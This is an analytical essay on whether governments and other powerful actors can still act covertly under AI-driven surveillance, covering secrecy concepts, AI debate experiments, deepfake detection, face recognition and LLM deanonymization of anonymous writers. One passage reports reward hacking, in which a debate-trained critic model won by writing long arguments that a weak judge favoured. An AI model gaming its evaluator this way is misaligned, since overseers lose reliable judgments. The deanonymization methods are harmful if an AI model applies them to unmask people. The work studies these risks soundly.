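# Covert action by powerful actors under pervasive AI monitoring

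## What covert action and AI monitoring are

Covert action is action whose sponsor intends to stay hidden or unacknowledged, even when the effects are visible. Governments have used it since antiquity to bring down foreign leaders, arm insurgents and bargain with enemies they publicly refuse to meet, and some rulers have used it against rivals at home. AI monitoring is the collection and storage of the traces people leave (images, payments, messages, movements), combined with artificial intelligence that identifies the people, links the records and interprets them. As AI monitoring spreads to more of daily life, it becomes unclear whether governments, security services, military commanders, company heads and the small groups around them can still act in secret. Much depends on what "secret" means, because the word covers several conditions, and an action can meet some of them without meeting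 others.

### Covert, clandestine, confidential, deniable

The US Congress wrote a definition of covert action into law in 1991. *A Matter of Trust* (Warner, 2019) calls this arguably the first statute in history to define the practice openly. The law, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as activity by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The activity itself can be visible. For example, Iranians saw their government fall in 1953, but the United States concealed the part its Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had played.

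Clandestine action, by contrast, is meant to go unnoticed. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine 2022), a Congressional Research Service paper, describes covert action as strategic concealment of the sponsor and clandestine action as tactical concealment of the activity. Recruiting a foreign official as a spy is clandestine because the spy is useful only while nobody suspects there is one. Confidential dealings are less secretive. Everyone knows that ambassadors meet ministers, and nobody objects if they keep the conversation private. Deniability is a fallback if concealment fails. In the Pentagon's dictionary, which DeVine quotes, a covert operation may either conceal the sponsor's identity or "permit plausible deniability".

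To illustrate the differences, suppose an interior minister is paying an armed militia in a border province.

- If parliament has voted money for "local security partners", and the ministry admits to the spending but withholds the names and amounts, the arrangement is confidential.
- If the militia trains on a remote estate and nobody outside a handful of people knows that it exists, the operation is clandestine.
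- If the militia burns down the offices of an opposition party, in front of the whole town, and the minister hides only the fact that he paid for it, the operation is covert.
- If the money passes through a trading company that belongs to his cousin, so that he can blame the cousin when a journalist traces it, the operation is deniable as well (whether anyone has to believe him is a separate matter).

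A real scheme would probably mix these. The minister might recruit clandestinely, use the militia covertly and keep the cousin in reserve.

He would also fall outside the American definition, which covers only US government action abroad. The same section of the code forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. It also exempts "traditional" military activities, and in 2018 Congress placed clandestine military operations in cyberspace under that exemption. These rules determine which official must tell which committee, and they are too narrow for the general subject. More usefully, Warner follows the scholar Adda Bozeman in treating the regime that runs the state as the actor behind a covert action. A regime may have different enemies from the state itself, and quite a few have aimed covert action at domestic rivals.

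### Act, sponsor and purpose

Warner calls an action covert if its effects are visible but someone deliberately hides its origin, sponsorship or purpose. If we include cases where the act itself is hidden, an actor may want to conceal the act, the sponsor or the purpose.

The minister could hide any one of them and leave the others in the open. For example, he might pay the militia from the public budget, under his own signature, as village guards against bandits, when he actually wants it to frighten voters before an election. Bank records would not expose him, because the payments are officially recorded and only their purpose is secret.

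The act, its sponsor and its purpose leave different evidence, which matters for monitoring. An act's footprint is the people, money, energy, equipment and communications it needs, and so the traces it leaves. A sponsor usually comes to light through records that link the militia's account to the trading company, the company to the cousin, and the cousin to the minister. Evidence of purpose is mostly in what people said to one another, or in a pattern of behaviour that outsiders then have to argue about. A technology that is very good at finding vehicles would therefore probably be much less good at finding motives.

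The Russian effort to influence American politics around the 2016 election shows how much the three can differ. Warner, drawing on special counsel Robert Mueller's report, describes how the Internet Research Agency ran Facebook groups and Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of American participants. The posts were public and meant to be read, but readers did not know who had written them or why.

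### How long a secret has to last

Planners of covert action often need secrecy only until the action is complete. Warner compares this with the secrecy of a military operation, which is vital until the operation succeeds and then matters less, or sometimes not at all. In 1943 the United States and Britain publicly demanded unconditional surrender from the Axis powers, yet small teams of officers secretly negotiated Italy's exit from the war that September, and later the surrender of the German forces in northern Italy. Two or three people could keep the talks secret, and secrecy no longer mattered by the time hundreds if not thousands of commanders, officials and troops had to carry out the agreement. The American wartime intelligence service was publicising some of its secret diplomacy within months of the war's end.

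Other secrets have to hold for years. A leader who has ordered a murder and plans to keep living under a working legal system needs everyone involved to stay silent for as long as a prosecutor might bring charges. A government needs lasting silence too if its foreign partners would die if their names came out. DeVine notes that William Colby, a former director of the CIA, thought it safest to assume that the American role in any covert action would eventually become public. Since 2014, US law has required the president to have a written plan for responding to the unauthorised disclosure of each type of activity within a covert action.

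Short-term and long-term secrecy call for different defences, and short-term secrecy may be more dangerous to the public. A minister who wants his militia to seize the capital over a weekend needs to keep the plan secret for only a few weeks, because after the seizure he appoints the prosecutors. An archive that would have convicted him in five years does not prevent the seizure. Exposure therefore means that an observer learns of the act or its sponsor while still able to respond.

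### Shallow and deep secrets

Writing about private law in 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, from deep secrets, which they don't. An employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret. If she doesn't know the meeting happened, the secret is deep, and she has no reason to start looking for it.

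David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) applies the idea to governments and revises it. A state is made up of many offices with different jobs and loyalties, so the same fact can be a deep secret to the public, a shallow one to a parliamentary committee and no secret at all to a dozen officials. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know that something is being withheld, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they know it.

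Which people know a secret can matter more than how many do. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leadership and a few White House officials know, they all have much the same training and habits. If several Justice Department lawyers also know, they may well object, try to stop the plot and take their objections to other officials, because their main job is to enforce the law. Timing also matters. Pozen would call the plot a deep secret even if the public learned of it immediately after the killing, because it would be too late to influence the decision.

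He acknowledges a difficulty that he calls the problem of specification. During the Second World War, every American knew that the government was developing weapons in secret, but hardly anyone imagined an atomic one. Whether the bomb was a shallow secret or a deep one depends on how broadly one describes it. Similarly, the minister's compatriots may know that his ministry has a secret fund without suspecting that it pays for a private army.

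Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a blog post written from the point of view of people who use the US Freedom of Information Act, points out that deep secrecy makes documents harder to obtain, because people cannot easily request a document they do not know exists. The legal scholar Condon has argued that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal acts by governments, and that scholars have paid this too little attention.

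The distinction between deep and shallow secrets matters for AI monitoring in a way that Pozen, writing in 2010, had no reason to discuss. A human investigation normally begins with a suspicion, but software that sorts through everybody's records can flag a trading company with no visible trade before anyone suspects it. This would give somebody a question to ask without revealing the militia, which roughly amounts to turning a deep secret into a shallow one.

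### Who acts and who watches

A powerful actor is a person or body that controls state force, secret services, large funds or advanced AI. Examples include presidents, ministers, intelligence chiefs, generals, the heads of very large companies and the few people each of them trusts. Unlike ordinary criminals, they can classify a file, order a subordinate to look away or spend heavily on concealment, and some of them run the monitoring themselves. But they seldom have an institution to themselves, so a small group at the top of a government may be hiding more from the rest of that government than from anyone else.

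The watchers are anyone able to collect and analyse traces. They include the police, auditors, inspectors and counter-intelligence officers of the actor's own state, the intelligence services of rival states, the press and the public. Oversight bodies, such as courts and parliaments, are also watchers. In the United States, the president must normally report a covert action in writing to the congressional intelligence committees before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit the report to eight congressional leaders and any others the president adds. Companies hold much of the raw material, since banks, telephone networks, online platforms and camera vendors keep records as part of their business.

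A watcher's ability to see a covert action is separate from its ability to do something about it. A hostile intelligence service may know everything about the militia and prefer to say nothing, while a reporter with one leaked invoice can publish it the next morning. The minister will therefore fear some watchers more than others, and a system that shows the whole affair to his own subordinates may worry him less than the reporter's invoice.

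### What AI adds to monitoring

Monitoring has four stages: collection, storage, identification and interpretation. Cameras, number-plate readers, phones, payment systems and websites collect the data. Intelligence services use the term ubiquitous technical surveillance for the combined online, financial, electronic, visual and travel traces that can expose an operation. Storage keeps these traces until somebody wants them. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in WBUR's February 2026 radio programme *Inside the AI surveillance state* that a passer-by might once have remembered your face for a while, but these systems can hold it indefinitely, in searchable form, and connect it with other records. Identification attaches a name to a face, a car or an anonymous account. Interpretation means working out what the named people were doing.

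Until recently, interpreting intercepted communications required people. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, December 2023) distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, from spying, which captures what they said. The internet made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everyone. Spying stayed expensive because someone had to listen to each tapped call and make sense of it, and there were never enough people to do this for everyone.

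Language models remove that limit. They can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, and an agency can run as many copies as it can pay for. Schneier admits that the tools miss things and make mistakes, as human listeners do. How often they err is an empirical question, but his argument depends on the tools being cheap and doesn't require them to be especially accurate.

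Storage makes the change larger because it allows searches backward in time, without a suspect in mind. One of Schneier's examples is a search for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, were turned off, and were turned on again an hour later moving apart. Another is to find an organisation's structure by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for the people who receive those instructions from them. Both patterns come close to defining a conspiracy, and they would match a minister with a militia as well as a group of civil servants trying to report him.

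James Ball, a journalist who worked on the 2013 leaks by the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the US National Security Agency gathered far more data than it could analyse. He recalls that the agency struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved. After spending billions of dollars, it could point only to finding one donation of $8,500 to a Somali militant group. Ball thinks existing language models can do the analysis that the agency could not, and that pervasive surveillance now depends on policy and budgets. This is a reporter's judgement, based on interviews with police, former intelligence officers and people in the industry. It may slightly overstate the last point, because if a machine flags ten thousand suspicious conversations, somebody still has to check them and decide what to do.

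### Deployment in 2026

At least 75 countries, including democracies, were already using AI surveillance in 2019, according to a count reported in Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares how six such systems run, using public documents and investigative reports examined mostly in July and August 2025.

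| System and place | What it does | Status according to Sania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Look for suspects in the street; 13 police forces use them | Expanding |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Joins biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, mainly on Uyghurs | Expanding |
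| Sfera, Moscow | Takes metro fares by face recognition; police have used it to detain protesters | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | Abandoned after bias audits |
| Lavender, Gaza | Identified suspected militants as targets for the Israeli military | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |

The four stages have advanced at different rates. In Xinjiang, according to reports that Sania and colleagues collected, sophisticated cameras and data links fed fairly simple rules for deciding whom to detain. London has cameras everywhere, as Ball observes, but nobody watches most of what they record. In February 2026, Hong Kong was still planning to add face recognition to its public cameras after legal and technical delays, according to *Hong Kong Plans Deployment of AI-Powered Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

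The owners of these systems also do not always control who watches. The researcher Benn Jordan used an ordinary commercial search engine to find the control pages of dozens of Flock's Condor cameras, which use AI to pick out people and follow them. He and the news site 404 Media established that at least 60 were open to anyone on the internet without a password. A stranger could watch live or download a month of recordings, as WBUR reported.

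The six systems in the table watch drivers, pedestrians, benefit claimants, passengers, an ethnic minority and the population of a war zone. None exists to watch ministers, but a minister's driver passes the same plate readers as everyone else, his cousin's company has a bank, and a militia's recruits carry phones. Concealment also has drawbacks even when it works. One may be the operations an actor never attempts, since Warner argues that covert action has always had to stay small to stay covert, though he thinks the internet may be loosening that rule. Asking whether powerful people can still act in secret therefore means asking whom they can hide from, for how long, and what they give up to do it.

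## The argument that secrecy is ending

A liar has to make his story fit the facts, while the facts fit one another without anyone's help. Cross-examination works on this principle, and some writers on AI think it will soon make lasting secrecy impractical even for governments. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. People and organisations leave traces in whatever they do, and they leave more as sensors spread.
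2. Traces of a real event agree with one another, even across sensors with different owners, because the same event caused all of them.
3. A false account has to agree with every one of those traces, including any that the liar doesn't know about.
4. AI makes it cheaper to check an account than to fabricate one, and the gap grows as AI improves.
5. Sensors, stored data and the means of analysing them stay in many independent hands.
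6. Secrecy that has to last therefore becomes too costly to keep up.

The conclusion applies to secrets as well as lies, because hiding something for years usually requires a false account of where the money and the people went. Proponents also argue that false records harm an organisation even if nobody outside checks them, because it ends up using them to plan and makes mistakes that a more honest rival avoids. Proponents expect powerful actors to respond by drawing attention away from facts they can no longer hide.

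The argument allows for exceptions. Lying may stay easy where sensors are sparse, or where events are too erratic for one record to serve as a check on another. Large actors may also be able to sustain lies that nobody else can. The exception for large actors is a problem for the argument, because the secrets of governments and very large companies matter most.

### A false alibi

Suppose the minister with the secret militia drives to its training estate one Tuesday night to meet the commander. He later tells an investigator that he spent the evening at home, and his wife confirms it. If the investigator has only their word, the minister only had to agree on the story with his wife. Once the investigator obtains records of that evening, the story has to fit those too.

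| Record | What it shows | Lie it rules out | Lie still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | His phone left the city at 19.10 and disconnected on the northern highway at 19.40 | He and his phone were at home | He was at home, and his driver had the phone on an errand |
| Vehicle | Plate readers recorded his car going north at 19.42 and south at 22.31 | The driver ran a short errand | The driver spent the evening in the northern town |
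| Payment | His card paid for fuel at 22.05, on a road well beyond that town | The driver stayed in the town | The driver went further north, with his car, phone and card |
| Camera | The fuel station's camera filmed him in the passenger seat | He was at home | He was visiting a friend in the hills |

The lie that still fits the evidence requires a friend in the hills. The friend's phone, car and bank card also produce records, and nobody created them to fit this story. The minister also had to say he was at home before he knew about the fuel station's camera, and each time he changes his story, the next change becomes harder to believe.

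The minister's story becomes harder to maintain as the number of independent records grows. Suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of making any one record fit his story. If the records are independent, the chance that all four fit is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With twenty records it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But if a single loyal official can edit all twenty, the chance returns to 90 per cent. The argument therefore depends on sensors remaining under the control of many different parties, and its proponents concede that central control would reverse the conclusion.

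The same arithmetic applies to honest people, because records contain errors. Camera clocks run slow, and plate readers confuse letters. If each record has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of truthful travellers with twenty records will have at least one that contradicts them. Records of real events agree only roughly, so someone still has to work out whether a discrepancy comes from a lie or a recording error.

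The records in the table also leave out whom the minister met and what they discussed. All four contradicted something he had said, and if no investigator had asked where he was, he would have given no account for them to contradict.

### Debates between AI systems

The premise that checking takes less effort than fabricating is the least obvious one, and it depends most on AI. Proponents support it with experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, better AI on both sides should favour the truth.

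The best-known test is Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They gave two language models a science-fiction story and a question about it, and assigned each model a different answer to defend, only one of which was correct. The judge never saw the story. After three rounds of argument, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time and AI judges 76 per cent. Without help, they scored 60 and 48 per cent. When a single model defended one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, human judges scored 78 per cent and AI judges 54 per cent.

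Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. The AI judges' accuracy rose in debates but fell when they heard from a single adviser, because the single adviser's added persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones.

The minister at a press conference is in the same position as the lone adviser, because his audience hasn't seen the underlying evidence. These results suggest that better AI would help him mislead people unless an informant or a rival intelligence service argues against him.

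The debaters could also quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. The researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations. The AI judges did worse without quotations and did best when only quotations were allowed. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent another story. So truth had an advantage when both sides drew on a record that neither could alter. An archive of sensor data might serve as such a record, provided that the minister can't edit it.

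Later experiments without the hidden story found smaller effects. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the solver in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. Further rounds of argument didn't help. This fits ordinary experience with auditors, who are little use to a board that doesn't read their reports, but with only five pairings the pattern is plausible rather than established.

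People with mistaken beliefs are a harder test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and recruited judges so that about half held a false general belief about their subject. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a lone adviser did not improve it. The gain is sizeable, but the judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. An earlier study of contested factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reports a smaller gain of 6.9 per cent from debate and a slight loss with a lone adviser.

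AI judges varied much more in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after a debate, while a small open model from Google fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The researchers also had AI judges deliberate in panels. When a panel consisted of three copies of the same model, outvoted judges abandoned a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of different models reversed the pattern. This matters for the premise about many independent hands, because ten watchdogs running the same model may provide fewer than ten independent checks.

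There is also some evidence against the idea that the gap grows as AI improves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models persuaded unsure listeners equally well of true and false claims. False claims did relatively worse only with listeners who were already confident of the truth. Few were, since people gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. In one of the experiments, truth also gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, which may mean that the advantage shrinks as persuasion improves.

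Together, the experiments support a claim narrower than the premise, that better AI favours the truth when someone equally capable argues for it using evidence that the judge can and does verify.

### Detecting fabricated evidence

A liar can also fake evidence. Proponents expect AI to detect fake images, recordings and documents as readily as it produces them, and it often does on familiar material. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores 50.

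Detectors' scores tend to fall sharply on new material. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine video generators to make fakes from the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events. Seven conventional detectors that had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent on public test sets averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent on the new clips, which is about as good as guessing. People recognised 52.9 per cent of the clips from closed-source generators as fake. When the researchers simulated how videos change as people share them on social media, the proportion of fakes that a group of specially trained AI models caught fell from 46.0 to 1.4 per cent.

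Other studies show the same pattern. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports that ten of twelve image detectors did worse on frames from generated videos than on generated pictures, and that one dropped from 92.2 to 55.4 per cent. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated on social media during 2024, on which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy.

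A deepfake detector's high test score may also show only that the fakes in the test were easy to detect. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), an audit of image, video and audio tests, compared specialised detectors with a very simple classifier built on a general-purpose model not designed to find fakes. The simple classifier scored close to the specialised detectors in all three media.

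Fake images of documents are harder to detect than fake images of ordinary scenes. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on existing photographs of receipts, tickets and book pages, existing photographs of ordinary scenes, and fakes of both made with the same generators. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine images, the best one caught 72.7 per cent of the fake scenes and 59.4 per cent of the fake documents. A page is mostly blank, so the signs of generation tend to be in a few small areas that a detector may not examine.

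*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Vinogradov found that publicly available image generators copied the look of identity documents but not the structural features that forensic examiners look for, and thinks the danger from such forgeries may be overestimated. This is reassuring about amateurs, but less so about governments, because they produce the genuine documents.

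The closest test of the alibi argument involves loan applications. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit 47 real bank statements, payslips and tax forms, replacing the names, addresses and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants. This produced 134 forged files. Some account and taxpayer numbers no longer matched, and the researchers knowingly kept those errors. Three experienced loan reviewers each examined one applicant's files without knowing that they included forgeries.

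Only 14 of their 132 judgements identified a real sign of forgery, and all 14 relied on numbers that disagreed. Reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where numbers clashed within a single file, and in 5 of the 78 where they clashed only across files. They found nothing in the 31 cases with no mismatch. Several reviewers complained about odd backgrounds and cropped transactions that were also in the genuine originals. The study is small, included no genuine files for comparison, and comes from Scam.ai, a vendor in the field. Still, the result fits the alibi example, because reviewers detected forgery only through inconsistencies and never from a file's appearance.

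AI could probably improve on the reviewers here, since software can easily do the tedious work of comparing a taxpayer number across forty-five files. But the forger can run the same software before he submits anything and correct every mismatch it finds. He can't check his forgeries against records he can't see, such as the bank's own copy of the statement. The checker's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from access to independent records, which AI makes easier to use but doesn't supply.

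### An adversary with a state's resources

These experiments measured how often judges and detectors were right, but the argument is about what each side must spend, which none of them measured. A detector that catches 60 per cent of forged receipts might ruin a petty fraudster but barely hinder a secret service that needs only one receipt to pass and can discard a hundred drafts.

Most of the fakes in these tests also came from people who were not trying to beat a particular detector. *VendorBench-100* (2026) points to studies in which small, deliberate alterations to an image defeated detectors that otherwise performed well. A state can buy the commercial detectors and practise against them in private. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild version of this problem at Google DeepMind, where a critic model trained to debate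 learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the weaker judge favoured long arguments. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer solved the problem, and debate then kept the judge reliable for much longer than training without a critic did, but no one can impose a comparable limit on a state.

A state may not need the kind of fakes that detectors test for. It can issue a real passport in a false name, register a real company or order a real official to sign an untrue statement. Software that looks for signs of image generation will find none in these documents. Only another record, such as a photograph of the same traveller under a different name, would expose the passport.

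Laboratory results could also greatly understate how easily a rival intelligence service can expose a state's lies. The loan reviewers were paid $25 or $30 to read documents they had not seen before, and they could not telephone the bank. An intelligence service can spend months on one suspicious payment and may have an informant inside the ministry.

Theory doesn't settle the matter. Elasky and colleagues describe formal debate protocols under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. This asymmetry favors honesty, as the wider argument requires. But the proofs cover only computation inside a formal game, so they don't account for tactics such as bribing a records clerk. Researchers are also still working on the problem of persuasive arguments that are too tangled for a judge to check. Proponents of the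 wider argument admit they have no proof that the advantage of truth will keep growing, though it seems right to them. They liken the question to an unsolved problem in mathematics, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They also accept that the advantage will vary by subject and that it depends on people continuing to build and use tools for checking.

### Brief actions

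The argument is about activities that persist. A militia has to eat, train and collect its pay every month, and each payment is another record that the minister's story must fit. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent each month, independent of earlier months, a scheme that lasts three years has about an 84 per cent chance of being exposed, compared with 5 per cent for a plot that takes a single month from start to finish.

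A brief action also leaves fewer traces to compare. If a minister gives one order in person to one man, the only record may be that they met. Investigators could still reconstruct the meeting afterwards, but checking takes time even when it is easy, and it usually starts after something has gone wrong. The argument is therefore much stronger for standing programmes, such as secret armies, long-running slush funds and false identities that officers use for years, than for a bribe, a killing or a weekend coup.

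## What AI monitoring detects and what it misses

The investigator who broke the minister's alibi already suspected him and needed the records of only one evening. A monitoring system that has to find the minister without a tip starts from billions of records, nearly all of them innocent. It has to identify people, work out how they are connected, interpret what they say and do, and pick out the few who are plotting. Researchers have tested identification closely and found it very accurate in good conditions, but comparable tests of picking out plotters are hard to find.

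### From traces to a finding

The system first links traces that belong to the same person. Face recognition compares the minister's face with named photographs. Software links a phone to him by looking for the one device that was near each camera when his face appeared. The phone number then leads to the bank and online accounts he registered with it.

Much of this material is for sale. In *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Sherman (2025) says his research team bought named records on thousands of serving American military personnel, some for as little as 12 cents each. He also cites a Justice Department report about a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel. According to a tip the FBI received in 2018, the hacker used an FBI official's phone number to get the official's calls and locations,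 and used Mexico City's cameras to follow the official.

Once the system has matched traces such as phone locations to people, it can link those who meet. It gives rare coincidences more weight than common ones, because two phones on a remote estate at ten at night, on four Tuesdays out of five, are much better evidence of a connection than two phones in a railway station at rush hour. Calls and payments add further links, and the resulting map might connect a minister to his cousin and to a militia commander.

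Language models then read whatever messages and transcripts the watcher holds, and similar tools now interpret video. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report on software that accepts searches in plain language. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones let an intelligence officer search for two men handing over a bag, a recently repainted vehicle, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. The passage gives no error rates, and innocent behavior can match searches like these.

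The system can also learn each person's routine and flag departures from it. This works best on people with predictable routines. An interior minister's job requires him to travel at odd hours, meet armed men and switch off his phone in secure buildings, so a trip to a training estate may not look unusual.

Once someone has been named as a suspect, an investigator can search stored records for that person's earlier activity and contacts. If a militia commander comes under suspicion in June, the investigator can list every phone that was at his estate overnight since January and every account that paid him, then repeat the search for each new name.

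A mistake early in this process causes errors in the later steps. If the software assigns the driver's phone to the minister, it will also record the driver's friends as the minister's. Benson (2024) wrote *Deciphering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance (UTS) with Data-Driven Analytics and Artificial Intelligence (D2A2)* for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. He warns officials not to assume that a rival understands everything its sensors detect. The rival also needs analysts, computing power, access to the data and a way to reach somebody who can act on the result. Benson asserts that America's rivals have substantial gaps in these areas but doesn't identify them, and language models have probably narrowed some of them since he wrote.

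### Faces and locations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. According to its guide to the results, NIST counts a miss when an algorithm fails to match a person with their own photograph in a gallery, and a false alarm when it matches them with someone else's. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that by early 2023 the leading algorithm was matching 99.88 per cent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary by the vendor Neurotechnology, gives what appears to be the same result as a miss rate of 0.12 per cent, with false alarms in 0.3 per cent of searches.

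Accuracy has kept improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the company behind the 2023 result, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest test scenarios. It says its errors in matching visa photographs to pictures taken at borders fell by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry. The company is reporting its own results, but NIST runs the test.

Even a very low false-alarm rate produces a lot of work when many people are scanned. Cameras checking a million passers-by a day against a large gallery would raise about 3,000 false alarms daily at the 2023 rate. The passers-by would also be harder to recognise than people in mugshots. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates come mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5 per cent of images the scores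 no longer separated true matches from false ones, and a person had to decide.

Face recognition was much less accurate on side views. Paravision's 2020 *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reports that the company's algorithm ranked first on side-view faces but still missed 39 per cent of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Newer algorithms are very likely better, but a fuel-station camera filming a man in a passenger seat at night still gets a poorer image than a police photographer would.

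Location records can identify people without a picture. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by de Montjoye and colleagues, which found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. To name the owner of the one phone that fits the four points, an analyst must learn from another source where that person was at those times.

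Identifying a private citizen's phone in location data may take some effort, but a minister's office publishes his diary. Anyone with the data could probably use a week of his public appearances to find his official phone, and also his secret second phone if he carried it with him. In this respect prominent people are easier to track than obscure ones, although they can afford better precautions.

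### Anonymous writers

Until recently, automated re-identification needed structured data such as film ratings or phone records, but language models can do it with ordinary prose. In the method that Lermen and colleagues tested, one model extracts facts about the writer from a set of posts, and a search finds the most similar people in a database. Further models then compare the shortlisted people and rate the confidence of each match, so the attacker can discard weak ones.

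The researchers tried this on 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then asked the system to find each person's account among about 89,000. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method. In a separate test, an AI agent with web access named 226 of 338 forum users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

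These people had published their own identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that the success rate may be lower for people who try to hide theirs. The finding about cost is firmer. A skilled investigator could follow the same clues, but not for thousands of people at a few dollars each.

Language models may soon be able to identify well-known writers without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates and no internet access. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. It also named the account behind 31 per cent of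 recent Reddit comments.

Results depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in a forum over the previous year, against 2 per cent for users with none. It named no reviewers whom it rated as completely unfamiliar. When it reported at least 25 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Rewording a text with an AI lowered accuracy considerably on some material, but the models still identified most of the writers they were most familiar with.

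A minister who has written newspaper columns for twenty years would risk being identified if he wrote an anonymous pamphlet, unless an aide wrote the columns. The risk would be much lower for a career intelligence officer who has never published anything. Attribution can also mislead, because writing styles can be imitated. When Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users whom it knew and could already identify, it attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real person in 45 per cent of cases. A confident match between a leaked memo and a general might therefore mean that a rival imitated his writing to frame him.

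### Rare plotters and false alarms

All these tests concern identity, where there is a right answer. Finding a conspiracy also means finding people with a particular intention, which very few people have. The share of monitored people who have it, called the base rate, largely determines how likely an alarm is to be correct.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting to seize power, and a monitoring system flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of the people flagged would be plotters.

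If the same system monitors 5,000 office-holders who have the means to seize power, and ten of them are plotting to do so, it flags practically all ten and about five innocent colleagues. About two thirds of the people it flags are therefore plotters.

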